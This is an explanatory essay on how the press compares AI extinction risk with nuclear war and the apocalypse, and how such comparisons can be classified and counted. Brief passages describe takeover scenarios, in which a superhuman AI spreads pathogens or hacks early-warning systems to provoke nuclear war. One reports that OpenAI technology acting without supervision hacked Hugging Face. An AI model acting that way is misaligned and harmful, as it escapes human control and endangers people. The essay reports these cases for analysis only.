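# Nuclear and apocalyptic comparisons in news about AI existential risk, and how readers may understand them

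## What is compared when the press sets AI beside nuclear weapons or the end of the world?

Journalists often explain the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity by comparing it with older dangers, above all nuclear war and the end of the world. The clearest example is the coverage of the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

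More than 350 people initially signed the statement, according to Roose's (2023) New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. A few signatories had worked on nuclear weapons policy, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations high representative for disarmament, and Christine Parthemore, who ran a centre on strategic weapons. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Nor did the chief executives of Google and Microsoft, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say*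 (2023), which carried the Washington Post's report.

The organisers kept the text short on purpose. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Few people from the leading companies signed it, and many critics thought the pause implausible, according to TIME's *AI Is as Risky as Pandemics and Nuclear War, Top CEOs Say*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the new text was meant to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

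The organisers also wanted to make the subject respectable. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an online forum, they said they hoped to bring it "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public without embarrassment. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the statement, said people used to mock his worries. In Gulf Times' *How valid is the risk of extinction from AI?*, he called extinction by out-of-control AI historically "the most controversial" of the risks. So the one-sentence statement kept the claim that had been hardest to make in public and left out nearly everything that might have split its supporters, including how extinction would happen, when, and how likely it is.

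Many reporters reworded the second half of the statement. Roose wrote that the signatories wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The Post's headline had "on par with nukes" and TIME's had "as Risky as". Criddle (2023) used a stronger verb, "rivals", in the Financial Times article *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals 'pandemics and nuclear war'*. The Daily Mail went furthest. It ran the line "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'" above *A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'*, a report by its science editor, Allen. The line put "as bad as nuclear war" in quotation marks, but nobody in the article used those words.

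Other headlines mentioned extinction but not nuclear war, including the Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) and the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. Further down, the BBC's reporters wrote that the statement "compares the risk to that posed by nuclear war". Channel 4 News' *Artificial intelligence could cause 'human extinction', AI leaders warn* (2023) began with "As apocalyptic warnings go, today is right up there."

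In *Experts are warning AI could lead to human extinction*, a piece in a CNN newsletter about the media, Darcy (2023) complained that news organisations had treated the letter as "just another headline" and that some had left it off their homepages.

### The danger under discussion

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. It is the most extreme form of catastrophic AI risk, which also includes very large harms from which people could recover.

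Researchers who worry about AI existential risk mostly describe two routes to it. One is loss of control, in which an AI system far more capable than people removes them because they stand in the way of its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave examples in an AFP explainer that Geo News ran as *Doomsday tech* (2026). Such a system might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to persuade people to start a nuclear war. It might also do something nobody has thought of, just as chimpanzees could not have listed the ways humans might wipe them out. Russell stressed that these fears are not about current systems.

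The other route is misuse, in which people use AI to kill on a huge scale. Russell thought this was the higher risk for "the next year or two". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the two separately in its contents, with biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

News stories compare different AI dangers to nuclear war and do not always distinguish between them. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 threats to health. Two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, could cause human extinction this century, according to *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026). The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk did not say how AI could cause extinction. A reader who saw both stories might reasonably think they were about the same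 danger, but they may not be.

Many people inside the industry take the risk seriously. Geo News reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, answered that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Abbass has a point about the numbers, though a danger can be real even when nobody knows how to calculate its probability.

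In 2023 the BBC quoted a different objection from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, that AI was "nowhere near capable enough". He was describing the systems of the time, and the claim is now dated. In 2026 AFP reported that OpenAI technology, operating outside human supervision, had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. This is far from extinction, but the argument that AI is too weak to be such a threat now needs to be made again for newer systems.

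On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, an argument that does not depend on how capable AI is. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's view that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves Altman's marketing. That may be so, but a company can profit from a true warning, and some of the people giving this one, such as a retired disarmament official, have no AI product to sell.

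### Some terms for comparisons

An analogy is a comparison that applies relations known from one thing to another. OpenAI's leaders used one in May 2023 when they proposed an international body that would inspect AI systems much as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear technology. Their analogy carries over the relation between an inspector and a dangerous technology, and it doesn't require software to resemble uranium. The familiar thing a comparison draws on is its source domain, and the thing it describes is its target. In the headline "on par with nukes", nuclear weapons are the source domain and AI is the target. The headline is a thin analogy because it carries over little except magnitude.

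A frame presents an issue by selecting some of its aspects, and suggests what the problem is and what people should do about it. The Post's reporters wrote that ChatGPT had started "an arms race" between Microsoft and Google. That phrase highlights rivalry and makes mutual restraint look like the remedy. Russell told AFP that AI needs licences, as aviation and medicine do, a comparison that presents AI as a product awaiting approval.

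A cue is a word, image or story element in a news item that can prompt a reader to make a comparison. VKTR's *Artificial intelligence leaders* recounts that when a television presenter asked the correspondent Jacob Ward how AI might escape human control, Ward answered with "the Terminator scenario", using a film's name in place of an explanation.

Such shortcuts depend on collective memory, the picture of the past that members of a group share through schooling, media, ritual and talk. Russell relied on it when he said that governments might act only after a "Chornobyl-scale disaster" and did not explain what had happened at the reactor. A reader who has never heard of Chornobyl would learn little from the phrase except that the disaster would be large.

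A comparison can also be implicit. The Nation tagged Klare's (2026) article about pathways to extinction, *How AI Could Kill Us All*, with "Nuclear Arms and Proliferation" and left readers to draw any comparison themselves.

### Four things a nuclear comparison can assert

Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons may be claiming that the harm would be equally severe, as in "as bad as nuclear war". Some speakers go further. Krueger told the Daily Mail that future AI systems "may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons". ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes a stronger claim by Elon Musk, who in 2018 called AI "far more dangerous than nukes".

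Severity is an ambiguous term because it combines how likely a disaster is with how much harm it would do. *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, a report on the statement, compared likelihood, saying AI could create "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war. The signatories had given no probability for either. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) treated the Lancet findings more carefully, with a summary that rated both dangers low in likelihood and very high in scale of harm.

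A comparison may instead assert that two dangers deserve equal priority in policy. The PA news agency took the 2023 sentence this way when it reported, in LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023), that the experts want the risks treated "with the same urgency as nuclear war". Such a claim can be right even when the dangers differ in size. If one danger is half as bad as another but almost nobody is working on it, a government might sensibly give both the same attention. Hendrycks argued partly along these lines when he told the Post that the issue was "underemphasized relative to the actual level of threat".

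A comparison can also claim similarity of mechanism, meaning that the harm comes about in a similar way. Krueger likens the spread of AI to the spread of weapons between states by warning that it may become impossible to prevent the "proliferation of dangerous AI". Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, rejected this kind of comparison in an interview with the Post shortly before the statement appeared. He said AI was already doing clear harm, but nobody had yet shown it "to be like nuclear technology".

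AI news also mentions nuclear war as a literal danger, one of the ways AI might kill people. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes AI provoking countries into firing missiles at each other. It adds that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, thought this impossible "at present" because of the safeguards on launch systems. The comparison and the literal danger can appear within a few lines of each other. In Allen's short article, Krueger compares AI with nuclear weapons, and another academic warns that AI disinformation could escalate a conflict into nuclear war.

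Finally, the press may compare AI with nuclear history, including scientists' regret over their invention, the arms race, and the treaties to contain it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) relies heavily on this comparison. It quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, on knowing that "the world would not be the same". Hendrycks then calls for the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and adds that the world has successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The release thus offers AI researchers two rather different models, regret after the event and foresight before it, which may or may not fit AI.

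The signatories of May 2023 made only one of these four claims, the one about priority. They made it loosely, since "alongside" puts risks on the same list without saying that they rank equally. The word "other" does imply that extinction from AI is a "societal-scale" risk, but that category is very broad, and two dangers in it need not be equally bad. The sentence doesn't describe how AI would do its damage or mention Oppenheimer or treaties.

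Readers can fairly infer that nuclear war was chosen for the list, out of everything governments worry about, to suggest that AI is a danger of that order. The organisers drew the same inference. The headline on their press release ended "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about severity. ControlAI's campaign page, *Extinction from AI*, likewise has the experts warning of a risk "on par with nuclear war", then prints the sentence they signed, which contains no such phrase. Many signatories may well have believed the stronger claim, but they signed a weaker one, which is how people who disagreed about so much could sign it together.

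### Three senses of "apocalypse"

The word "apocalypse" appears nowhere in the statement either. Journalists supplied it, and they do not always mean the same thing by it.

In news stories about AI, "apocalypse" often means human extinction. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) explains in the summary under its headline that AI "could kill the entire human species". IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) uses the word the same way in reporting a warning that AI could "usher in the apocalypse".

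People sometimes use "apocalypse" loosely to mean any very great disaster, even one that people survive. The BBC listed several scenarios from the Center's website, including misinformation that destabilises society and humanity becoming helplessly dependent on machines. It then reported that LeCun thought "these apocalyptic warnings" were overblown. Dependence on machines would be a terrible outcome, but it would leave survivors.

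In its oldest, religious sense, an apocalypse is a revelation (the Greek word means "uncovering") that ends one age and begins another. This idea can appear in AI news without the word. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) quoted the March letter's prediction that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". Such a change might be terrible or wonderful. Someone who understands "apocalypse" in this sense expects something to come afterwards, which extinction rules out.

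### What a text says and what a reader takes from it

These distinctions describe the texts, and close reading of an article will not reveal what beliefs, feelings or memories a reader takes from it. One person who sees the headline "on par with nukes" may conclude that extinction is likely. Another may be confident that governments will manage AI as they have so far managed the bomb, or convinced that technology companies are promoting their products again.

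Public figures still make claims about readers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that reports likening the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear war would worry people, and that he wanted them to be reassured. His guess that people would be concerned was reasonable, but he offered no evidence for it.

The journalists of 30 May are a partial exception, since they also read the sentence and published their interpretations. But the press release had already used the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War", so a headline with "on par" in it may reflect how a reporter understood the 22-word sentence or may only repeat the press release's comparison.

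## When is a comparison explicit and when is it implicit?

The signatories of the 2023 statement named nuclear war but left readers to work out what AI has in common with it. Some headline writers stated the likeness themselves, with phrases such as "on par with nukes". We can distinguish such cases by asking whether the text names the source domain, here nuclear weapons or the apocalypse, and whether it states the likeness by saying that AI resembles, equals or exceeds the source.

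The comparison is explicit if the answer to both questions is yes. If the answer to either is no but the text still invites a comparison, the comparison is implicit, because the reader has to supply the missing part. For some texts, both answers are no and the text invites no comparison.

This is a working tool for sorting news about AI. It isn't an established measure, and nobody has checked how often two people using it would agree.

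### From direct claims to familiar plots

The plainest comparisons are stated outright, as in Digi.no's Norwegian headline *– KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* (2026), which means "AI is like nuclear weapons". Norwegian newspapers use an opening dash to mark a quotation, so the site was reporting someone else's claim, but the comparison is still explicit. A writer in Scientific American made a more precise comparison, arguing that a nuclear bomb can kill millions "without any consciousness whatsoever" and that AI could do so "in the same way". Readers can tell that the shared feature is the ability to kill on this scale without a mind, and they don't need to apply anything else about bombs to AI.

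A list like the one in the 2023 statement names the source domain without saying that AI resembles it, so the comparison is implicit, though only just. A literal mention can look similar. The warning in Geo News that AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war" describes something AI might cause, so it is not a comparison.

Writers can also borrow a source domain's vocabulary without naming it. "Doomsday", "fallout" and "arms race" are common examples, but they evoke their source domains to very different degrees. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* describes Musk as worried about catastrophe "Not from nuclear fallout, but from artificial intelligence", where the word "nuclear" makes the source domain explicit. If a reporter wrote about the fallout from a failed product launch, most people would take the word to mean "consequences" without thinking of anything nuclear.

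"Arms race" can even be literal. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of British newspapers, quotes a 2015 report on scientists who feared a "military AI arms race", by which they meant weapons. The phrase is a metaphor when it describes Microsoft and Google competing over chatbots.

A comparison is faintest when it rests only on a similar plot. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses the resignation alongside earlier departures, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023 and Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024. In each, someone who helped build something powerful leaves and warns the public about it. The article never mentions the atomic scientists. A reader who knows about their regrets may think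 of them anyway, while another may think of Frankenstein or a tobacco company whistleblower. Unless something else in the article suggested a nuclear comparison, the plot would be too little evidence to call it an implicit one.

### Eight examples

On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said people should be "super careful with AI". He added, "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The comparison is explicit because Musk names the source domain, nuclear weapons, and states the relation with "more dangerous than". "Potentially" weakens the claim but doesn't make the comparison less explicit.

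Reporters then changed parts of the comparison. The headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) changes the target from AI to robots, although an AI system need not have a body. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) opens with "It's not a nuclear war that Elon Musk fears the most." The tweet mentions weapons, but it doesn't mention war or rank Musk's fears. The tweet and the two articles each make a different explicit comparison.

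In the book Musk was recommending, Bostrom wrote that "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The word "like" makes the comparison with a bomb explicit, but Bostrom doesn't specify a nuclear one. In the next sentence the children can hold it to an ear and hear it ticking, which suits a time bomb much better than a nuclear warhead. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore implicit at most. Nerlich groups the passage with Musk's tweet as "the bomb metaphor", which is reasonable for a survey of bomb talk, but a count of nuclear comparisons would need to keep them apart. The two men were also making different points, as Musk was describing how dangerous the technology is and Bostrom how immature its owners are.

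The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, explains "intelligence explosion" as a speculative event in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon far exceeds the human brain. On its own, the phrase is a doubtful case of implicit comparison because it neither names a weapon nor states a likeness. "Explosion" might bring to mind dynamite, a gas leak or population growth, and people who use the term every day may picture nothing. But Bostrom used it in the same sentence as his comparison to children with a bomb, which brings back the word's literal meaning. Coders should therefore judge the phrase in context rather than rely on a list of suspicious words.

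Nerlich gives the title of an April 2023 Financial Times article as "The dangerous race to God-like AI". The comparison with a deity is explicit because the headline names God and "-like" states the likeness. Whether it is also apocalyptic depends on whether the reader thinks of a god who creates worlds or one who ends them. The word "race" could suggest an arms race or a running race. The headline reminds Nerlich of a British one from 2007, "We will have the power of the gods", in which the godlike beings were people.

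The headline of Witt's (2025) New York Times essay, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, can be read as a plain prediction. So can CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, which has no source domain and therefore contains no comparison. Witt's headline is a weak implicit comparison with the apocalypse because "end the world", unlike "kill us all", has a long religious history, though a coder could reasonably disagree.

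Further down, Witt mentions nuclear weapons by name, which makes the comparison explicit. He uses it to point out a difference, writing that physicists realised within months of discovering fission that it could be used to build a bomb, whereas AI researchers still disagree about which dangers are real. Someone who coded only headlines would miss this comparison.

*Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports Nolan's statement that AI researchers call the present an "Oppenheimer moment". The phrase uses a man's name to stand for the making of the atomic bomb, which seems close enough to naming the source domain to count as explicit. TechRadar's summary makes the comparison explicit by calling the emergence of AI "akin to" the early work on fission. The illustration is a still from Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, so some readers may recall the film rather than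 the historical events.

In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) names the event and poses the likeness as a question. The comparison is better coded as explicit, even though a question strictly states nothing, because the phrase "AI Hiroshima" gives readers both the source domain and the likeness. It is much less clear what an AI Hiroshima would consist of. It could be a destroyed city, the first use of a weapon, or a shock that finally makes governments act.

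Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) ran with a photograph of Anthropic's website on a laptop. The headline echoes the street preacher's warning that the end is nigh, but the photograph adds nothing to this allusion. Brown's story about how AI could "trigger the apocalypse" came with an image described as "AI and human reaching out to one another". It may remind some viewers of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, in which the hands of God and the first man almost touch. For them, the image evokes the beginning of the world, while the headline is about its end. Others will see a friendly robot. Because the image doesn't state a comparison, any comparison it makes is implicit.

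### Where careful coders could disagree

Whether a comparison is coded as explicit or implicit depends largely on how much of the article coders consider. The headline of Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) doesn't mention AI, but the summary does, and it states the lesson that the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, holds for the age of AI. One coder could correctly call the headline implicit while another correctly calls the article explicit.

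Coders also have to check what the comparison is about. Lichtenberg's article uses "chain reaction", a phrase that a search for nuclear language would find, to describe how a belief spreads through the public when people keep hearing it. Likewise, DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprinted profile of the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, explicitly compares two kinds of people when it calls him Silicon Valley's version of "a doomsday preacher".

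A writer may also state a likeness in order to attack it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy "off course". The article names the source domain and discusses the likeness at length, under a photograph of Oppenheimer. Counting it as just another nuclear comparison would misrepresent its argument, but leaving it out would hide that its readers see AI and the bomb together. It is better to record the writer's attitude separately, as endorsing, rejecting or merely reporting the comparison.

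News reports can also make it unclear who made a comparison. Nerlich quotes a Times article from 2015 in which Musk called AI our "biggest existential threat", "taking the mantle from the hydrogen bomb". Musk had said the first part in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The phrase about the hydrogen bomb is outside the newspaper's quotation marks, and it isn't in the passage quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. It looks like the reporter's addition, so a coder who credited it to Musk would probably be counting the press's comparison as his.

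### The Metaphor Identification Procedure

Linguists had a similar problem with metaphor, since researchers relied on intuition and their intuitions differed. Pragglejaz Group (2007), in *MIP*, set out a procedure to make the decisions explicit. It has four steps:

1. Read the whole text to understand what it is about.
2. Divide it into lexical units, which are mostly single words.
3. For each unit, work out its meaning in this context. Then ask whether it has a more basic meaning in other contexts today. Basic meanings tend to be more concrete, more precise, older or closer to bodily action, and they need not be the most common. If there is one, decide whether the meaning in context contrasts with it but can be understood by comparison with it.
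4. If so, mark the unit as metaphorical.

The group analysed a newspaper sentence about the Indian politician Sonia Gandhi, who was struggling to convince voters that she was fit to wear the "mantle" of a political dynasty. The basic meaning of "mantle" is a garment, but here it means a family role. Because people can understand the role in terms of the garment, the word counts as metaphorical. The group classified six of the sentence's 27 units this way.

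Bostrom's sentence about children and a bomb is a good test. It opens with "Before the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and has 17 units if each word counts as one.

"Before" means "faced with" here, but its more concrete meaning is "in front of", so it is metaphorical. "Prospect" is too, if the coder's dictionary still lists the sense of a wide view over a landscape. "Explosion" is also metaphorical, because it refers here to a rapid growth in ability, which differs from a violent burst but is understood by comparison with one. "Intelligence" is arguable, because a coder might hold that its basic meaning applies to people. The small grammatical words have no relevant, more basic meaning.

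The procedure does not mark the next words, "small", "children", "playing" and "bomb", because each has its ordinary meaning inside the simile. It therefore marks "explosion", which many readers will pass over, but not "bomb", which is hard to miss. The Pragglejaz Group excluded similes on purpose, because it wanted to find words used metaphorically, and a simile can make a comparison with words used literally.

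A later version of the procedure closes the gap. Steen, Dorst and colleagues (2019), in *MIPVU*, added a category called direct metaphor for words that keep their ordinary meaning but bring in a foreign subject for comparison. They also have coders mark signals such as "like" and "more than". Under their rules, the children and the bomb are a direct metaphor and "like" is its flag. (They use "implicit metaphor" too, but in a narrow grammatical sense, for cases such as a pronoun that refers back to a metaphor.)

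Musk's tweet uses a form of "more than", which is on the linguists' list of signals, but a direct metaphor has to bring together two distinct domains. AI and nuclear weapons are both dangerous technologies, and one can compare them as literally as motorcycles and cars. The tweet is the clearest explicit comparison in this section, yet it may contain no metaphor. This is the main reason for having a separate test, since the linguists' procedures find metaphors and a comparison between AI and the bomb may not be one.

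Six developers of the original procedure independently coded a 676-word newspaper article and agreed unanimously on about 82% of the words. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.7. By one common standard, that is only marginally reliable. The strictest coder marked 78 words as metaphorical, and the most lenient marked 125. They coded the article before discussing it, and discussion usually increases agreement. But they were also senior specialists who had worked together for five years, so researchers who count metaphors in AI news using less experienced coders with less time should expect lower agreement.

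Finding a metaphor also proves very little by itself. *Metaphor in usage*, a study of large samples of British English, found that about one in 7.5 lexical units was related to metaphor, and that most of these had no signal such as "like". News about AI will be full of metaphors, as all news is, and the relevant ones here are those that draw on nuclear weapons or the end of the world.

*Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse* (Esbrí-Blasco, 2024) adapted the procedure for blog posts about AI and described metaphors of slavery and alien invasion. Esbrí-Blasco chose vivid metaphors over duller ones, such as AI as a tool, so the study helps explain how a metaphor works but can't show how common it is.

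### What the procedure misses

Worn-out metaphors are the hardest for the procedure, because it depends on whether today's readers still notice the comparison, and a dictionary can't always settle that. "Pedigree" comes from the French for a crane's foot, which a family tree was thought to resemble. Since nobody now sees the foot, the group counts the metaphor as dead. "Doomsday" falls somewhere between a living metaphor and a dead one. It originally meant the day of the Last Judgement, and a regular churchgoer may still hear that meaning, while someone else may hear only "disaster". In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the word is close to a technical term. One subheading is "Is doomsday possible yet?", and another uses "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

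A word may also have several source domains. "Arms race" could recall the Cold War or the battleships that Britain and Germany built before 1914. *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025), a column about the media "freaking out" over AI, takes its title from a film about the Vietnam War, so the source domain could be the Book of Revelation, the war or cinema. The procedure can show that a word is metaphorical, but not which source a reader would think of.

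Steen and colleagues' rule for doubtful words is "When In Doubt, Leave It In". This suits linguists who want to catch every possible metaphor. In a count of nuclear comparisons, it would include every "race" and "explosion", so much of the total would be a result of the rule.

Checking individual words misses comparisons made through a plot. The group's example is the fog at the start of Dickens's *Bleak House*, which is real fog in the London of the novel and also stands for the muddle of the English courts. The scene is a metaphor even though the word "fog" is used literally. If news reports of a resignation are comparisons at all, they also make the comparison through the events they describe, because every word in them can be literally true.

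The procedure doesn't cover pictures or layout either, though the group hoped others would develop similar methods for them. The "DoomsdAI" headline links AI to doomsday by capitalising the word's last two letters, so a coder who heard it read aloud would write down "doomsday" and miss the reference to AI.

The group also made no claim that its steps match what ordinary readers do when they meet a metaphor.

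### Implicit comparisons and implicit memory

In this field, "implicit" can describe a culture's memory as well as a comparison in a text. The memory scholar Astrid Erll proposed the term "implicit collective memory". *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) quotes her definition of it as "the recurrent use of mostly schematized memorata" which remains, for most of a group, "not intentional, non-conscious, and not visible". Memorata are things remembered. They are schematised when people have reduced them to an outline, such as a stock image, a stereotype or a story without its names. The definition covers only most of a group, and a historian or a newcomer may easily see what everyone else takes for granted.

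Lagerkvist and colleagues apply the idea to prominent people in AI, whom they call AI prophets. Like the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, these people warn of doom and promise salvation, but none openly claims that tradition. One of the article's examples is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2017 that society had lost its optimism about the future and that the only way he knew to get it back was to create abundance through technology. Altman doesn't name a prophet or liken himself to one, so any biblical comparison in his words is implicit at most.

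The resemblance is real, but it is weaker evidence of a shared biblical memory than the article suggests. Doctors, insurers and opposition politicians also warn people about a danger and then offer a way out. A close reader can find this pattern in a text, but to show that it comes from biblical memory, a researcher would need evidence about the people who use it, such as whether those raised on other scriptures, or none, talk about AI differently.

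An explicit comparison can rest on memories that nobody notices. The headline "AI is like nuclear weapons" states its comparison openly, but readers need some picture of nuclear weapons to understand it. One reader may imagine a single bomb destroying a city, and another the decades since 1945 in which no country has used one in war. Neither the readers nor the headline's writer need be aware of choosing a picture. An implicit comparison, in turn, can depend on something the reader has to notice. "DoomsdAI" never states that AI is like doomsday, but the pun works only if the reader recognizes the word "doomsday" in it.

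Occasionally a speaker spells out the story behind a comparison. In the talk in which he called AI our biggest existential threat, Musk also said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He then reminded his audience of "all those stories" in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said that it "didn't work out". The comparison is explicit, and so are the story and its ending, but Musk didn't explain why stories about demons should be a guide to what computers will do.

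## How often do these comparisons appear in AI news, and who makes them?

There doesn't seem to be a published count of news stories that compare AI with nuclear weapons. Researchers have counted related things, such as articles that mention both AI and the apocalypse, sentences that present AI as dangerous, and phrases like "arms race". These counts are fairly good evidence that AI news became more alarming after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but much weaker evidence of how often nuclear weapons come up in it.

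The longest data series covers uses of "apocalypse" and "apocalyptic" in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post from 1980 to 2023. Erik Bleich, who studies press coverage, and Christopher Star, who studies the apocalypse in the ancient world, described it in an article for The Conversation. They collected every article containing either word, excluded those centred on religion or entertainment, and found 9,380 that mentioned at least one of four dangers: nuclear war, disease, climate change and AI.

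Until the end of the Cold War, the three papers connected the apocalypse with nuclear war more often than with any other threat. Climate change and disease both passed nuclear war in the 1990s, and climate change dominated the 2010s. After COVID-19 arrived, the papers connected disease with the apocalypse in nearly three times as many articles from 2020 to 2023 as in the previous ten years. AI was practically absent through 2015, but in 2023 it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war did for the first time.

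Bleich and Star rank the subjects but don't give AI's exact share, so AI may have passed nuclear war by a little or a lot. They don't report that it passed climate change or disease. Some of the rise is probably because newspapers wrote far more about AI in 2023, which would have produced more articles with both words even if the coverage had been no gloomier. An article also counts whether its author fears an AI apocalypse or mocks people who do.

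Bleich and Star treat their figures as a measure of public concern, relying on research which found that the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. That research was mainly about Americans' views on policy, so it may not apply to fears about the end of the world. The Independent's article on the findings, *Dinner party conversation turns morbid*, went further and described the end times as a common topic over dinner, although Bleich and Star hadn't studied conversations.

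### Warnings after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied news coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They gathered 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it.

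They then used software to label words in the 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation each word describes. "Warn", for example, belongs to a situation with a speaker and a topic, and "risk" to one in which something may cause harm. (Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are much narrower than the frames of a news story.) The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That is a modest change, but because many more articles were being published, the number of such articles in the sample rose from about 50 a month to about 380.

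Some sentences with danger-related words don't present AI as the danger, such as those about software that catches fraudsters. So two people read 400 of the sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% in one reader's coding and from 31% to 67.5% in the other's. Much of the increase came from stories about fraud and abuse, but the share about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% in one reader's coding and from 16% to 30.5% in the other's. This group would probably include warnings of extinction as well as politicians' vague remarks about "the dangers of AI".

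The sample ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the *Statement on AI Risk* came out. The news had therefore become more alarming before the signatories mentioned nuclear war, and few of the headlines with "on par with nukes" appear in the results.

The change varied between newspapers. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, scored 1,682 headlines from ten American and European papers over the same year for "AI anxiety". The average score rose by 10.6%, but it fell by 6.8% in the five national papers and rose by 61.4% in the five regional ones. They suggest that newsrooms new to the subject were less equipped to cover it calmly. The score combines nine features of a headline, including references to the future, pronouns, easy wording and whether AI is the one doing something. It has little to do with the end of the world, so a headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your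 wedding speech?" might well score as fairly anxious.

### Arms races, killer robots and an "AI Fukushima"

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked for language closer to nuclear history. It found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI among 7.9 million published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 1,702 (1.4%) described AI as a competition, for example as an "arms race", and 480 (0.4%) were about "killer robots", meaning weapons that choose their own targets. Killer robots were most prominent in 2015, when campaigners for a ban were especially active. By 2020 they appeared in 0.2% of AI articles.

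Neither figure is a count of nuclear comparisons. The search for the competition frame matched mentions of AI within 20 characters of "arms race" or "Sputnik", but also of "battle" or "rivalry", so stories about companies competing for engineers counted too. The search for the killer robots frame included the terms "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", so its total may include stories about extinction that don't mention weapons. Even with these broad searches, and two more frames about jobs and economic growth, Imbrie and colleagues found any of their four frames in only 2.6% of AI articles. Many of the remaining articles were ordinary business news.

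Some of the competition language came from companies' press releases, not from journalists. PR Newswire, which distributes these releases, was the largest single source, with 380 uses. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 509 uses, or about 30% of the total. Imbrie and colleagues conclude that outlets for general audiences had converged on the idea of competition, but part of what they measured was companies' own marketing. By contrast, the New York Times alone supplied a quarter of the references to killer robots.

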